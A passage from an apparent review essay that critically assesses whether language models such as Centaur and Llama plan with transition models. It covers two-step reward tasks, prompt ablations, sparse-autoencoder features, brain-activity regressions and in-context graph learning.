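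Liu and Ding's tests with missing and misleading instructions don't seem to justify so strong a conclusion. The record of the trials describes much of the task, so a reader could work out a good deal without the instructions. Centaur's training also didn't reward following instructions. If a transcript shows someone mostly pressing the I key, then I is the best prediction of that person's next choice, whatever the instruction at the top. The condition with only the choices is more informative, because it shows that habits in a sequence of key presses can be enough to beat a cognitive model on some tasks. But Liu and Ding tested only the four tasks on which Centaur fits people best, and the two-step task was not one of them.

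Oh and Gobet ran a more systematic version. They compared the full prompt with one that had no instructions, one that also hid the content of the trials, and one that kept little more than the choices. To hide the content, they replaced details of the stimuli and outcomes with phrases such as "some points" and left the layout of each trial unchanged. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

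R = (ln k − NLL with the altered prompt) / (ln k − NLL with the full prompt)

where k is the number of options, so that ln k is the score for guessing. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

Averaged over eight small models and 27 experiments, R was 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with the content hidden and −0.26 with only the choices. The same order held for all eight models. Oh and Gobet also tested Centaur itself, with these results for the two-step experiments:

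| Centaur's NLL | Full prompt | No instructions | Content hidden | Choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kool and colleagues, 2016 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| Kool and colleagues, 2017 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Zorowitz and Niv, 2023 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

Without the instructions, Centaur kept about three quarters of its advantage in the first experiment and about 94% in the other two. So its predictions depend very little on the sentence explaining that each ship usually flies to one planet. But the sequence of key presses alone is clearly not enough for this task.

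Scores well above 0.69 mean that Centaur was often confident and wrong. For some other experiments, Oh and Gobet suggest that a model may mistake a placeholder for a real stimulus. The high scores in the two-step task may also have a simpler cause. When each planet has its own two aliens, a model that doesn't know which planet the person reached can't tell which pair is on offer. Guessing evenly among all four aliens gives a score of 1.386 on the second choice. Averaging this with 0.693 for the first choice gives 1.04, which is within the range in the table.

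Either way, these results cannot show that Centaur uses transitions. Hiding the content removes the rewards along with the planets, and a model-free learner would also fail without rewards. A latent-state learner of the kind Akam and colleagues simulated would fail too, because it needs to know where each reward occurred. A more revealing test would be to change only which planet the record pairs with each ship, and see whether Centaur's prediction for the next first-stage choice changes.

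### Predicting a choice and playing a whole session

In all of these tests, the prompt contained a real person's choices up to the trial being predicted, which makes prediction easier than it may appear. A person who plans will choose the same ship many times in a row while its usual planet often gives rewards. A model that predicts a repeat of the previous choice will be right on most of those trials, because the previous choice already reflects the person's planning.

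Suppose someone repeats their first-stage choice 75% of the time. A model that always gives repetition a probability of 75% has an NLL of 0.56 on those choices, without using any information about rewards or planets. If both figures are 80%, the NLL is 0.50. Such a model would play the game badly on its own, because it could not learn which ship was better.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, call these predictive and generative performance. In a generative test, the model makes a choice, the task supplies the outcome, and both go into the prompt for the next trial. The prompt never includes human choices, so the model's mistakes can build up.

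They tried both on a task with two options, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds swapping after 50 trials. The predictive test used choices from a simulated learner. Centaur predicted these better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adjusted only weakly to the swap. In some of its 32 runs, it kept choosing the option that had been better before the swap until the end. Llama's switching looked more like the simulated learner's.

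Namazova and colleagues found a similar split in the horizon task, which measures whether people explore more when they have more choices ahead of them. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own play didn't show the effect. But Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored like people in this task and earned similar average rewards (54.1, against 52.8 for people). It's not clear why the two groups disagree.

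The main generative evidence on the two-step task comes from Binz and colleagues, because Namazova and colleagues did not test it. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play whole sessions and then estimated how model-based the choices were in each run. The distribution of estimates had two peaks for both people and Centaur. They describe runs in which "learning is purely model-free, purely model-based and mixtures thereof".

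This is better evidence for planning than any of the NLL figures, because the record contained no human planner to imitate. The estimate still comes from choices alone, and strategies that only mimic planning can also score high. An estimate from a few hundred choices is also noisy, so a run estimated as "purely" model-based may be a mixture.

However, because the spaceships' letters change between sessions, Centaur can't rely on fixed responses as Wang's network probably did. To switch ships after winning on an unexpected planet, Centaur has to infer during the session which ship usually goes there, unless something like the order of the names in the prompt indicates it. Its choices in the model-based runs therefore probably depend on some information about the transitions. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether Centaur combines this information with the values of the planets, as a planner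 would.

### General models with retrieved outcomes

Da Pelo and colleagues asked whether language models without Centaur's fine-tuning could fit human choices as well as Centaur. If they could, a good fit would not be evidence of a human-like mechanism. Their systems used retrieval, in which a search step finds a relevant passage in a file and adds it to the model's prompt.

The five general-purpose models had NLLs of about 0.54 (Llama 4 Maverick), 0.55 (GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o), 0.56 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.58 (DeepSeek-R1). Da Pelo and colleagues compared these figures with the magic-carpet results, where Centaur had scored 0.51 and the cognitive model 0.61, and concluded that Centaur's fit was less special than it seemed.

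Besides describing the task, the file listed, for every trial, which planet each ship would reach and whether each of the four aliens would give treasure. The instructions told the models to base their choices only on this file and did not mention the person's earlier choices. People playing the game don't know these outcomes in advance. The outcomes can still help predict their choices, probably because an alien that gives treasure on a given trial is more likely to have given it often before, and people tend to choose such aliens.

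As a control, Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current trial's rewards from the file. The NLL rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, which is almost as bad as guessing. So the experiment does not show that general models can predict two-step choices from the information available to a player. It also can't show that a good fit is possible without a transition model, because the file gave the models each trial's transitions.

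Another problem is how Da Pelo and colleagues estimated the hosted models' probabilities. Centaur's NLL comes directly from the probabilities the network computes. These were not consistently available for the hosted models, so they asked for each of 300 decisions 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's. They did this at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model give its most probable answer every time. A model that puts 60% on one ship should then pick that ship on every call. In practice the answers varied because hosted models are not perfectly repeatable, but the amount of variation is a poor guide to the underlying probabilities. Da Pelo and colleagues say that the comparison with Centaur is descriptive and not like for like.

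The models' close fit to people is also somewhat surprising. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* reports that the training which turns a base model into an assistant consistently makes it match human behaviour less well. All five models were post-trained assistants or reasoning models, whereas Centaur started from a base model. The outcomes in the file probably explain the close fit.

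Da Pelo and colleagues also report that the difference between Llama 4 Maverick and Centaur was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.095), and call it negligible. By the same approximate test, the other four models fitted significantly worse than Centaur. A non-significant result means only that the test did not detect a difference. The estimated difference between Maverick and Centaur was 0.028, more than a quarter of the gap between Centaur and the cognitive model, and the estimate used only as many decisions as one person makes in a session. Showing that two models perform equally well requires choosing a margin too small to matter and showing that the difference lies inside it, as Binz and colleagues did for rewards in the horizon task.

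None of this supports the stronger reading of Centaur's results. Orr and colleagues argue in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur proposes no mechanism of cognition, however well it predicts. Their argument doesn't depend on whether any other model can match Centaur's NLL.

### Brain activity

Binz and colleagues also examined Centaur's internal activations, but they did not look for a transition model. They used brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a two-step task, with either the magic-carpet story or an abstract one. They gave Centaur the same sessions and recorded its residual stream before each choice and after each outcome. They then fitted a linear regression on two blocks of scans to predict activity in each region of each person's brain from these activations, and tested it on a third block.

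Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did (p ≤ 0.001 in every comparison), and the variables of a conventional cognitive model predicted it much less accurately than either. According to Da Pelo and colleagues, Centaur's correlation with the scans peaked at about 0.37. Binz and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on behaviour brought the network's representations closer to human brain activity.

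The regression works like a probe, except that it predicts a brain signal instead of a fact about the task. It can succeed by using anything that affects both the network and the brain, such as whether the person has just won or whether the trial has reached its second stage. A cognitive model has only a handful of variables, so it was always likely to predict brain activity less well than thousands of activations. Fine-tuning also improved predictions of brain activity in people reading unrelated sentences, who had no choices to make. The improvement was small (0.007, p = 0.045), but it suggests that some of the gain may have little to do with decisions.

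In response, Da Pelo and colleagues prompted general models to give, with each choice, a prediction of activity in 14 brain regions. The predictions' average correlation with human scans was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1. They take this as a sign that high correlations with brain activity are easy to obtain.

But the prompt included an example of the activity in all 14 regions for each of the two choices in a trial. The two examples correlate at 0.89, because visual areas are far more active than the deeper regions in both. A model could therefore score about as well as these three did by repeatedly copying one profile. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that part of the agreement may have arisen this way.

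Their measure also differs from the one it was meant to put in perspective. It compares the pattern across regions at a single moment, whereas Binz and colleagues predicted how each region changes over time. A model that repeated the same profile at every step would score very well on the first measure and zero on the second, so high scores on the first are no reason to dismiss the second.

Neither analysis identifies what in a network's activations produces the match. Binz and colleagues leave it to future studies to determine how Centaur represents knowledge and processes information, and suggest using sparse autoencoders and attention maps.

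## What is found inside language models during reward-learning tasks

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) took the closest look so far inside a language model playing a two-step task. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a simple two-step game, used sparse autoencoders to split its activations into features, and compared these with the quantities that a reinforcement-learning algorithm would compute. They first released the study in 2024, before the argument over Centaur. Centaur is based on the slightly later Llama 3.1, so the results concern a related model, not Centaur itself.

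### Llama's choices in a two-step game

In this game, going left always led to a state called Apple and going right always led to Orange. Llama then chose left or right again and received points. The prompt contained a record of the earlier episodes and told Llama to get as many points as possible. Each of the 100 runs lasted 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven so that the record would include a range of outcomes. After that, the researchers sampled each choice directly from Llama's next-token probabilities.

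Llama scored well above chance and often found the best route, while the smaller 8B version stayed roughly at chance. Because the early choices were random, Llama could not have identified the good ones from the record of actions alone, so it almost certainly used the points.

The researchers then fitted several simple learners to Llama's choices. One was Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm:

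| Learner | Total NLL |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2,729 |
| Q-learning that ignores future rewards | 2,864 |
| Repetition of earlier actions | 5,745 |

These are totals over all choices, so they can't be compared with the averages for Centaur. If they cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, Q-learning scored about 0.59 per choice and the short-sighted learner about 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The difference between the two learners was small but consistent across runs (p = 0.001). Q-learning also did better than a learner that copied the actions from the highest-scoring episode so far.

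The first choice never earns points directly, so a learner that ignores future rewards has no reason to prefer left or right. Q-learning's better fit therefore shows that Llama's first choices depended on later rewards, as a planner's choices also would.

### A feature that resembles a prediction error

Q-learning updates its values with a temporal-difference error, which extends the reward prediction error to choices that pay off later:

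δ = r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)

Here r is the reward just received, s' is the state reached, and γ is a discount on future reward, set to 0.99. The maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. Like the simpler error, this error has no term for where the action usually leads.

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers. The training data included two variants of the game in which either the rewards or the transitions changed partway through a run. The feature that best matched the Q-learning agent's errors was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58, so it shared about a third of its variance with them. Each autoencoder had room for 16,384 features, but only a few dozen were active in this task, so there were far fewer candidates for a match. However, the researchers chose to average the agent's errors over its last four transitions partly because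 this fitted the activations well.

To test whether Llama used the feature, they replaced the activations in block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction before each choice and set the feature to zero. Llama played significantly worse, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Zeroing a different feature in that block, the one least correlated with the error, did not make its choices less like Q-learning. Multiplying the first feature by −10 also made later features match the agent's values and errors less closely.

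So Llama's choices depended on this feature, but whether the feature carries a prediction error is less certain. The control feature may have varied little during the game, in which case removing it would do little harm whatever it represented. A feature that was just as active but unrelated to the error would have been a better control.

In the published version, the researchers repeated most of the analyses with Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Neither model played as well as Llama, and the fitted learners predicted their choices less accurately. Yet features in both models correlated with the errors about as strongly as Llama's did, so a network can apparently contain such features without using them well. The researchers reported no interventions on either model.

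### Why the game cannot reveal a transition model

Demircan and colleagues did not compare Llama with a model-based agent in this game. The game had no rare transitions, so the usual pattern of staying and switching could not appear. When every action has one fixed destination, a planner and a Q-learner also end up with almost the same values. For both, going left is worth about as much as the best action in Apple. A feature that correlates with one learner's values would therefore correlate with the other's too.

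The runs in which the transitions changed might have distinguished a Q-learner from a planner. Suppose the best action is worth 9 points in Apple and 6 in Orange, and going left suddenly starts leading to Orange. Ignoring the small discount, the Q-learner's error is 6 − 9 = −3. With the study's learning rate of 0.1, its value for going left falls only from 9 to 8.7, so it keeps going left for a long time. A planner that relies on the latest transition lowers the value to 6 at once. The researchers showed that the feature in block 34 reacts to such changes, but the Q-learner's error does too, so this isn't evidence of a transition model. How quickly Llama changed its first choice would have been more informative, but they did not report such a comparison.

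A second experiment was closer to Centaur's usual task of predicting someone else's choices. Llama was given records of 50 Q-learning agents navigating a 25-square grid and predicted their moves. Zeroing four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agents' errors made its predictions significantly worse, while zeroing control features made little difference. But the agents were themselves model-free, so tracking their values would help predict their moves regardless of how Llama would choose its own.

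Other work casts doubt on how widely language models learn from reward in this way. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, giving them records of past attempts with their rewards. Flipping, randomising or removing the rewards left the models' improvement almost unchanged, and shuffled or corrupted records helped as much as real ones. The points do seem to have mattered in Llama's two-step game, so whether models learn from reward may depend on the task.

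Signals like the one in block 34 may also occur outside games. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that encode a temporal-difference error during written reasoning. This error is the change, from one paragraph to the next, in the model's estimated chance of reaching a correct answer.

### Learning a hidden graph without rewards

The third experiment by Demircan and colleagues is more relevant to transition models, because it compared two ways of representing transitions. They gave Llama a sequence of everyday words, such as "cake" and "horse", generated by a random walk on a hidden graph, and asked it to predict the next word. The graph had 15 words in three groups of five. Each word had four neighbours, and two words in each group had a neighbour in another group. They assigned the words to positions in the graph at random in each run, so Llama could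 not have learned the graph during training.

Since each word has four equally likely successors, no predictor can expect to be right more than 25% of the time. Llama reached this ceiling after about 100 steps and averaged 24.3% overall. This is limited evidence of a transition table, because a network could also reach 25% by always naming just one of the four successors, such as the word that followed the current one the last time it appeared.

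When the researchers reduced the activations to two dimensions, the three groups gradually emerged over the layers. From about block 20, a linear probe could also pick out the words that connect one group to another, even in unseen runs that used different words. Predicting the next word doesn't require this information, although it would be useful for planning a route.

The researchers then compared Llama's features with two learners. One counted how often each word followed every other word, which gives a transition matrix T. The other used temporal-difference errors to learn a successor representation M, a table of expected future visits.

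| Quantity | Maximum correlation with Llama's features |
|---|---|
| Successor representation | 0.62 |
| Transition matrix | 0.49 |
| Errors used to learn the successor representation | 0.60 |
| Surprise at the next word, given the transition matrix | 0.18 |

Demircan and colleagues conclude that Llama represents the graph much as a successor representation does, and learns it in a similar way. A second similarity measure, which did not use autoencoders, gave the same ranking.

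However, the two tables are closely related. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) gives the formula for calculating M from T, which one can also write as a series:

M = (I − γT)⁻¹ = I + γT + γ²T² + …

Here I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The second term is the one-step transition matrix, and the later terms cover longer paths. Solving for T gives T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ, so an exact successor representation contains all the information in T for that way of moving around the graph, although a network that stores M might never compute T from it.

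The first term also gives M an advantage in the comparison. M counts the current word as a visit, so its entry for "cake" is high whenever the current word is "cake", while the entry in T is zero because no word follows itself. Llama has to represent the current word, so its features would correlate with M to some extent even if they contained no information about future words. The errors used to learn M contain the same term. Leaving this term out would make the comparison a fairer test of whether Llama represents more than one step ahead.

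An intervention gave some evidence that Llama uses what it represents. When the researchers switched off the feature in block 64 that best matched the successor errors, accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. Random guessing among the 15 words would score 6.7%, so Llama lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. With the feature off, later features also matched the successor representation less well, and the groups were harder to see in the next layer. The researchers describe control features for the other two tasks but none for this test.

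### What the graph experiment means for the critique of Centaur

In the graph experiment, Llama inferred from the prompt which words lead to which, and represented structure beyond the next step. This is good evidence against the idea that a forward pass in a language model involves no information about transitions. But it does not contradict Da Pelo and colleagues if by an "explicit" representation of transitions they mean something narrower, such as a separate table of probabilities.

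This is still far from model-based choice. The graph had no actions, so the relevant quantity was the chance of moving from one state to another, T(s,s'). Llama only had to predict the next state, and there were no rewards to combine with T(s,s'). *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that a model can represent a graph from its prompt and still fail to use it flexibly.

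Such predictive maps can also support choices, at least in networks trained to make them. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) found that the activations of transformers trained on reinforcement-learning tasks came to reflect the hidden layout of an environment, although they were not trained to represent it. If Llama chose actions using a successor representation, revaluation tests should reveal it, but Demircan and colleagues did not run any.

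### Using internal features to model human choices

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, used a language model's features to improve a model of how people play the two-step task. They sorted the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, into 270 groups, so that the features in each group tend to be active on the same material. Another language model described what each group seemed to do.

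They then looked for people whose choices in the two-step task Gemma predicted better than the standard hybrid of model-based and model-free learning did. They gave GPT-5.2 the choices, the hybrid model's fits, and a summary of the features linked to Gemma's advantage, and asked it to propose improvements. A second agent turned the proposals into code. For comparison, they also ran the same agents without the feature summary.

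The researchers scored each model by its AIC, which is 2k + 2 × NLL, where k is the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. The scores are averages over participants whose data played no part in the search:

| Model of human choices | Parameters | AIC, first dataset | AIC, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hybrid | 5 | 268.77 | 478.29 |
| Extended using choices only | 18 | 268.73 | 473.53 |
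| Extended using choices and features | 24 | 262.45 | 465.95 |

The features seem to have helped the agents find a better-fitting model. But the researchers refitted all 24 parameters to each new person's complete set of choices, so the result is sensitive to how strongly the score penalises parameters. AIC adds a penalty of two points per parameter. BIC, another common score, adds the logarithm of the number of observations, which is about 5.5 points per parameter in the first dataset and 6 in the second. Under BIC, the five-parameter model would beat the 24-parameter one by about 61 points in the first dataset and 64 in the second.

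The new model does contain a transition model. The standard hybrid assumes odds of 70/30 from the start, whereas the extended version estimates them by counting:

T(s|a) = (n(a,s) + 1) / (n(a) + 2)

where n(a,s) is how often action a has led to state s, and n(a) is how often the person has chosen a. An action that has led to red seven times out of ten gets an estimate of 8/12, or 0.67. The person's reliance on planning can then change with how uncertain these estimates are.

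This hypothesis is about people and is not a finding about Gemma. The summaries mentioned processes such as outcome tracking and switching between policies, and GPT-5.2 may well have taken the idea that people learn transitions from published research. Sun and colleagues did not show that any of Gemma's features encode where a first-stage choice leads. They also predicted brain activity in ten people playing the task, with an average correlation of 0.355, compared with 0.341 to 0.344 for more generic features of the same model. Both analyses test whether useful information is present. The researchers changed feature groups in other experiments, such as those on false answers and refusals, but report no intervention for the two-step task.

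### Inferring a hidden rule that reverses

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies a task in which, as in the two-step task, the best response depends on a hidden situation that changes without warning. On each trial, the model sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", and has to answer left or right. A correct answer earns $25 or $5. From time to time, the correct answers to all four words reverse. A model that has inferred the hidden rule needs only one surprising outcome to change its answers to the other three words, while a model that learns each word separately has to relearn all four.

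The researchers tested 11 open Llama and Qwen models, reading each choice from the next-token scores after a single forward pass. They counted a session as showing inference if the model was right significantly more often than chance on the first new word after the surprise. Only 16.2% of sessions met this standard, though the share was higher for larger models.

In sessions with inference, the activations represented the hidden rule in a way that generalized better across words. A linear classifier trained to tell the two situations apart using one pair of words was right 85% of the time on other words, compared with 75% in sessions without inference. The difference was clearest in the later layers.

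This task doesn't require a transition model, because the answer determines only the payoff, not which word comes next. The model has to track something closer to the running belief of Akam's latent-state learner, which only mimics planning. The study therefore supports this alternative as much as it supports planning, since a language model that can infer a hidden situation in one pass could use the same ability in a two-step task.

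Zeng and Wang also retrained the models. Fine-tuning on examples of the task raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1% and made the representation of the hidden rule more consistent across words. Training the models only to arrange their activations in this more consistent way, without any text prediction, raised the share to 43.2%. Accuracy on the first new word rose by about 21 percentage points when they applied this second kind of training to the later layers, and by a non-significant 5 points when they applied it to the early ones.

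This is some evidence that the arrangement matters for behaviour, but retraining changes the weights and can alter much besides the arrangement. The second kind of training also sorted the activations by the true situation and the correct response, which indirectly gave the models information about the answers. Shifting the representation of the hidden rule during one forward pass, with the original weights, would test more directly whether a model uses that representation. If it does, the shift should reverse its answers to all four words together.

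## Whether models use the graphs they infer from a prompt

Demircan and colleagues found that Llama can predict the next word of a walk over a hidden graph, but this doesn't show that Llama can use the graph for anything else. Most research on this question builds on a simpler task that Park, Lee and colleagues used in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025). They placed 16 everyday words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid that had nothing to do with the words' meanings. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words, produced by moving at random between horizontal and vertical neighbours, without mentioning the grid in the prompt. They measured accuracy as the total probability that Llama gave to neighbours of the current word.

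### How activations come to match the graph

For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the activations at its most recent occurrences. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these averages differ most, and plotted the words along the first two. With a long enough prompt, words from a grid graph formed a slightly distorted grid, with neighbours next to each other. Words from a ring graph formed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, as in the graph.

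The new layout doesn't necessarily replace the old one. When the researchers shuffled the days of the week around a ring, the first two components still showed the usual order of the week, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth.

Because such pictures can mislead, they also calculated the Dirichlet energy, which measures how far apart neighbouring words are in the activations:

E = Σ A(i,j) ‖h(i) − h(j)‖², summed over all ordered pairs of words

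Here h(i) is the average activation for word i, and A(i,j) is 1 if the two words are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose three words lie in a row, apple–car–bird, and each has a single number as its activation. With the values 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, because the sum counts each pair twice. If car and bird swap values, the energy rises to 2 × (4 + 1) = 10. Giving every word the same value would bring the energy to zero without representing anything, so later studies divide the energy by the same sum over all pairs. That sum is 12 in both cases, so the ratios are 0.33 and 0.83.

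In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict valid steps. They also changed the first two components of the current word's activation to match those of another word. On the grid, Llama's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random change.

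The researchers concluded only that the components have "some" causal role. The components differ from word to word, so changing them may simply make the network treat the current word as a different one. A network that had memorised each word's neighbours separately would respond in the same way.

### Why next-word accuracy is not enough

Every step of a random walk goes to a neighbour in the graph. A network can therefore always predict a neighbour of "apple" either by recalling which words have followed "apple" before or by using a complete map of the graph. We can't tell from its accuracy, however high, which method it uses.

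Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that recall is enough. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head, the units that carry out attention within a layer. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each position. An induction head then finds the positions that came just after earlier occurrences of the current word, and copies the words it finds there into the prediction. Arditi switched off the heads that did this most strongly:

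| Heads switched off in Llama 3.1 8B | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Switching off the 32 induction heads more than halved accuracy, but the grid was still visible in the activations. Switching off the previous-token heads disrupted the grid. Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of these heads, because they mix each word's activation with that of the previous word, which is always a neighbour on the grid. To test this, Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added the average of its neighbours' vectors to each one. After this single step, principal component analysis showed a clear grid.

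This simple model doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the prompt. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a possible reason in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They prove that if attention averages over a word's neighbours, the averages stabilise as the prompt gets longer, and repeating the process over many layers leaves mostly gradual differences across the graph. The proof takes the attention pattern as given and concerns only the shape of the activations, so it doesn't show whether the model uses them.

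Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. They calculated how accurate a model would be if it needed to see a word only once to know its neighbours:

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

where n is the number of words in the graph and l is the length of the prompt. For 16 words, this gives more than 99% after 100 steps, whereas Llama took about 1,000 to reach 90% in Arditi's reproduction. Llama is evidently not a perfect copier. But an imperfect one, which needs to see each pair many times, would also improve slowly.

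The geometry seems to be more than a by-product, however. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three directions that best captured the grid, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. With the top 32 copying heads turned off, accuracy was 28%, and removing the grid directions as well lowered it to 20%, barely above the 18.8% expected by chance. These results suggest that most of the accuracy comes from copying, but that the directions containing the grid also contribute.

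### Applying the layout to a new task

A better test requires the model to produce something that the walk doesn't supply directly. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, by Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, calls a representation "deployable" in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and "inert" if researchers can read it from the activations but the model doesn't use it. Showing that a representation is deployable therefore takes a successful intervention, not just a successful probe. A transition model would need to be deployable in a further sense, because a planner has to apply what it learned from past transitions to a new choice.

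Lepori and colleagues tested four open models, three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 13B. In their main task, the prompt begins with a random walk on a grid of words and continues with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it. The model then has to apply the rule to a new word. All four models represented the grid's layout in their activations.

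On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right for both one-step and two-step rules, barely better than the 33% they could have scored with simple guessing strategies. For the one-step rule, they could guess any word that had appeared next to the given one. For the two-step rule, they could use elimination. Only eight words on this grid have a word two steps below them, and the prompt shows six of these pairs. Those pairs use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, which leaves three to guess from.

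When the prompt instead listed each word with its coordinates, some of the models scored above 75%, so they could learn the rule from examples. Their main difficulty was using a layout they had to infer, and walks of 1,500 words didn't help.

The layout was also weaker in the examples of the rule, where it was needed. The same words had higher normalised Dirichlet energy there than in the walk, which means that their activations matched the grid less closely.

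Even a short delay could lower accuracy. In another test, the models only had to continue the walk, but the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens separated it from the prediction. Accuracy was much lower than when the walk was part of the model's own reply, although the layout was about as clear in the activations. This would fit Arditi's account, because an induction head matches the current token to its earlier occurrences, and here the current token was no longer a word from the graph.

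Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, helped models use the layout by putting up to 32 worked demonstrations before the real question. Each demonstration had its own walk, its own arrangement of words and examples of the same kind of rule. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families. Demonstrations on graphs of a different shape also helped, so the models can't simply have copied answers from them. Lepori and colleagues had tried a similar prompt without success, but they used only three demonstrations, all of which kept the words in the same places.

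A probe could recover which words were neighbours equally well with and without demonstrations, but the demonstrations shifted the layout into largely different directions in the activations. Erasing the directions the probe relied on reduced the model's accuracy more than erasing random directions did, and this difference was larger when the prompt included demonstrations. The model therefore seems to rely more on the layout once it has seen how such layouts are used. The experiments don't show that the shift into new directions makes the layout usable, because the shift and the increased reliance occurred together.

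### Walks that mix two graphs

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate inference from copying by giving Llama 3.1 8B walks that switched between a grid and a ring, with each stretch of 100 words coming from one graph. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words in different arrangements. When half the stretches came from each graph, principal component analysis recovered both layouts, in directions at right angles to each other. The researchers argue that copying would have produced a single blend.

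That argument is weaker than it looks, because principal components are always at right angles, so this part of the result comes from the method. The researchers also don't report applying Arditi's mixing step to two graphs at once, which might produce two layouts as well. Their energy measure doesn't support the argument either. It should fall as the layout improves, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828 while the ring became clearer in the plots.

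They also found that Llama needed more context to learn the grid than the ring, which they interpreted as a preference for simpler structures. But the grid has 24 links and the ring has 16, so a model that only copied links from the prompt would also need to see more for the grid.

The interventions are more informative. In the first, the researchers used 200 pairs of prompts, one from each graph, that ended in the same word. They measured how strongly Llama preferred that word's neighbours on one graph to its neighbours on the other. Then they patched the activations at the last position of one prompt, the donor, into the other. Patching after layer 16 moved the preference 60% of the way to the donor's, patching after layer 26 moved it 86%, and patching after layer 30 moved it almost 99%.

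The last figure is unsurprising, because only two of the model's 32 layers remain and the activations already largely determine the answer, however the network arrived at it. To test for copying, Kowalyshyn and colleagues looked at links that had never occurred in the receiving prompt. Patching in the late layers favoured these too. However, the donor prompt contained 1,400 words from its own graph, so those links had almost certainly appeared there many times, and an answer copied from the donor prompt would carry over in the same way.

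For the second intervention, they averaged the activations from 1,000 grid prompts, subtracted the average from 1,000 ring prompts, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations in new ring prompts:

| Vector added, at the highest strength | Share of the grid–ring gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Grid minus ring | 45% |
| Random vector of the same length | 2% |
| Difference calculated with shuffled graph labels | −1% |

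Adding the vector in reverse moved the preference the other way, by 19%. This is better evidence that Llama represents which graph it is on, because the researchers added the same vector whatever the current word was, and it can't contain a list of each word's neighbours. But the vector might favour words near the middle of the grid, which have many neighbours and come up most often in a random walk. This could explain part of the effect if the words kept their places across prompts. The vector also had much less influence on particular links that the prompt had not shown.

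Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that Llama infers the overall structure and copies recent transitions at the same time. Ransome's results also suggest a mixture. A model could therefore often do well on a choice that depends on transitions by recalling what followed an action before, even if it also represents something more general.

### Relations stated in words

In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues introduced CogEval, an early behavioural test of whether language models build cognitive maps and plan with them. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) lists it among the evaluations that revealed limits in adaptive planning. Later models' performance depends a lot on how they learn about the map.

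Lepori and colleagues also tested two Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5, reasoning models from 2025 that write out intermediate steps. These models did better than the open models when the words lay on a line, but still failed when they had to infer a grid. When the prompt described the grid, the two Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly.

Smaller models can also combine stated relations without written reasoning. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and read the models' answers from their next-token probabilities. Models with more than about ten billion parameters reliably inferred relations that the text didn't state, such as Carol being Alice's granddaughter. They could also do this when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

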